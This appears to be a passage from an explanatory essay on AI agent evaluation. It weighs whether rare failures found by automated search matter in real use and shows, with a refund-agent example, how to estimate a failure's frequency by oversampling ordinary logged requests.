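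### The argument that found failures are warnings

Rare failures can still matter if an agent runs often enough. A condition that occurs in 1 of 100,000 runs occurs about ten times a day if an agent handles a million runs daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general: events that nobody saw during development can become prominent in public use. However, a search doesn't reveal whether the condition occurs in 1 of 100,000 runs or 1 of 10 billion, and at the lower rate the same agent would encounter it about once in 27 years. A shop with 1,000 requests a day would encounter even the 1-in-100,000 condition only about every 100 days. And if the agent with a million daily runs already fails 10,000 times a day for other reasons, ten more failures matter only if they are worse than the rest.

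A rare trigger can also expose a common weakness. A search might find that the refund agent fails for a customer with 10,000 orders. No shop has such a customer, but the agent fails because it reads only one page, and that habit affects 2.3% of requests. Similarly, a model that converts units without being asked in Kim and colleagues' coffee problem may do so in other problems. But some weaknesses are narrow, such as the errors that one of the models kept making when it multiplied 35 by 43. When Huang and colleagues tested suspected causes on new tasks, the error never came back for about half of those causes. A developer therefore can't assume that an odd failure comes from a common weakness.

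The argument's last claim is that searches find problems that ordinary testing would miss. The evidence is strongest for rare failures, such as those of the humanoid policies that never fell in random tests. The claim is weaker for frequent problems. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replies to ordinary conversations would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator habit before release, without a search for difficult cases.

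Both arguments depend on how often the cause of a failure occurs in real use, which can't be determined from how odd the configuration is or where it appears on a list. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a failure in a language model from estimating its probability.

### Testing one odd failure against ordinary requests

A developer can determine whether a particular failure represents ordinary use with a modest number of runs. For the customer with 10,000 orders, the suspected cause is that the agent reads only the first page. The developer therefore counts the logged requests in which the orders don't fit on one page, and finds that they make up 2.3% of the total. The developer then runs the agent on a random sample of 100 of these requests and 900 of the others.

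Suppose the agent fails on all 100 long lists and on none of the 900 other requests. Its true failure rate is probably at least 97% on long lists and at most 0.33% elsewhere. Weighting these rates by each group's share of use gives an overall rate between about 2.2% and 2.6%. If the developer had drawn all 1,000 requests at random, the agent would have failed about 23 times, and the estimate would have ranged from about 1.5% to 3.4%. The odd failure was useful because it showed which requests were worth oversampling.

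Suppose instead that the agent reads ordinary long lists correctly and succeeds on all 100. Its failure rate on them is then probably below 3%, so these failures would affect less than 0.07% of all requests. The agent still fails with 10,000 orders, but the developer has good reason to give that failure low priority unless a much larger customer signs up.
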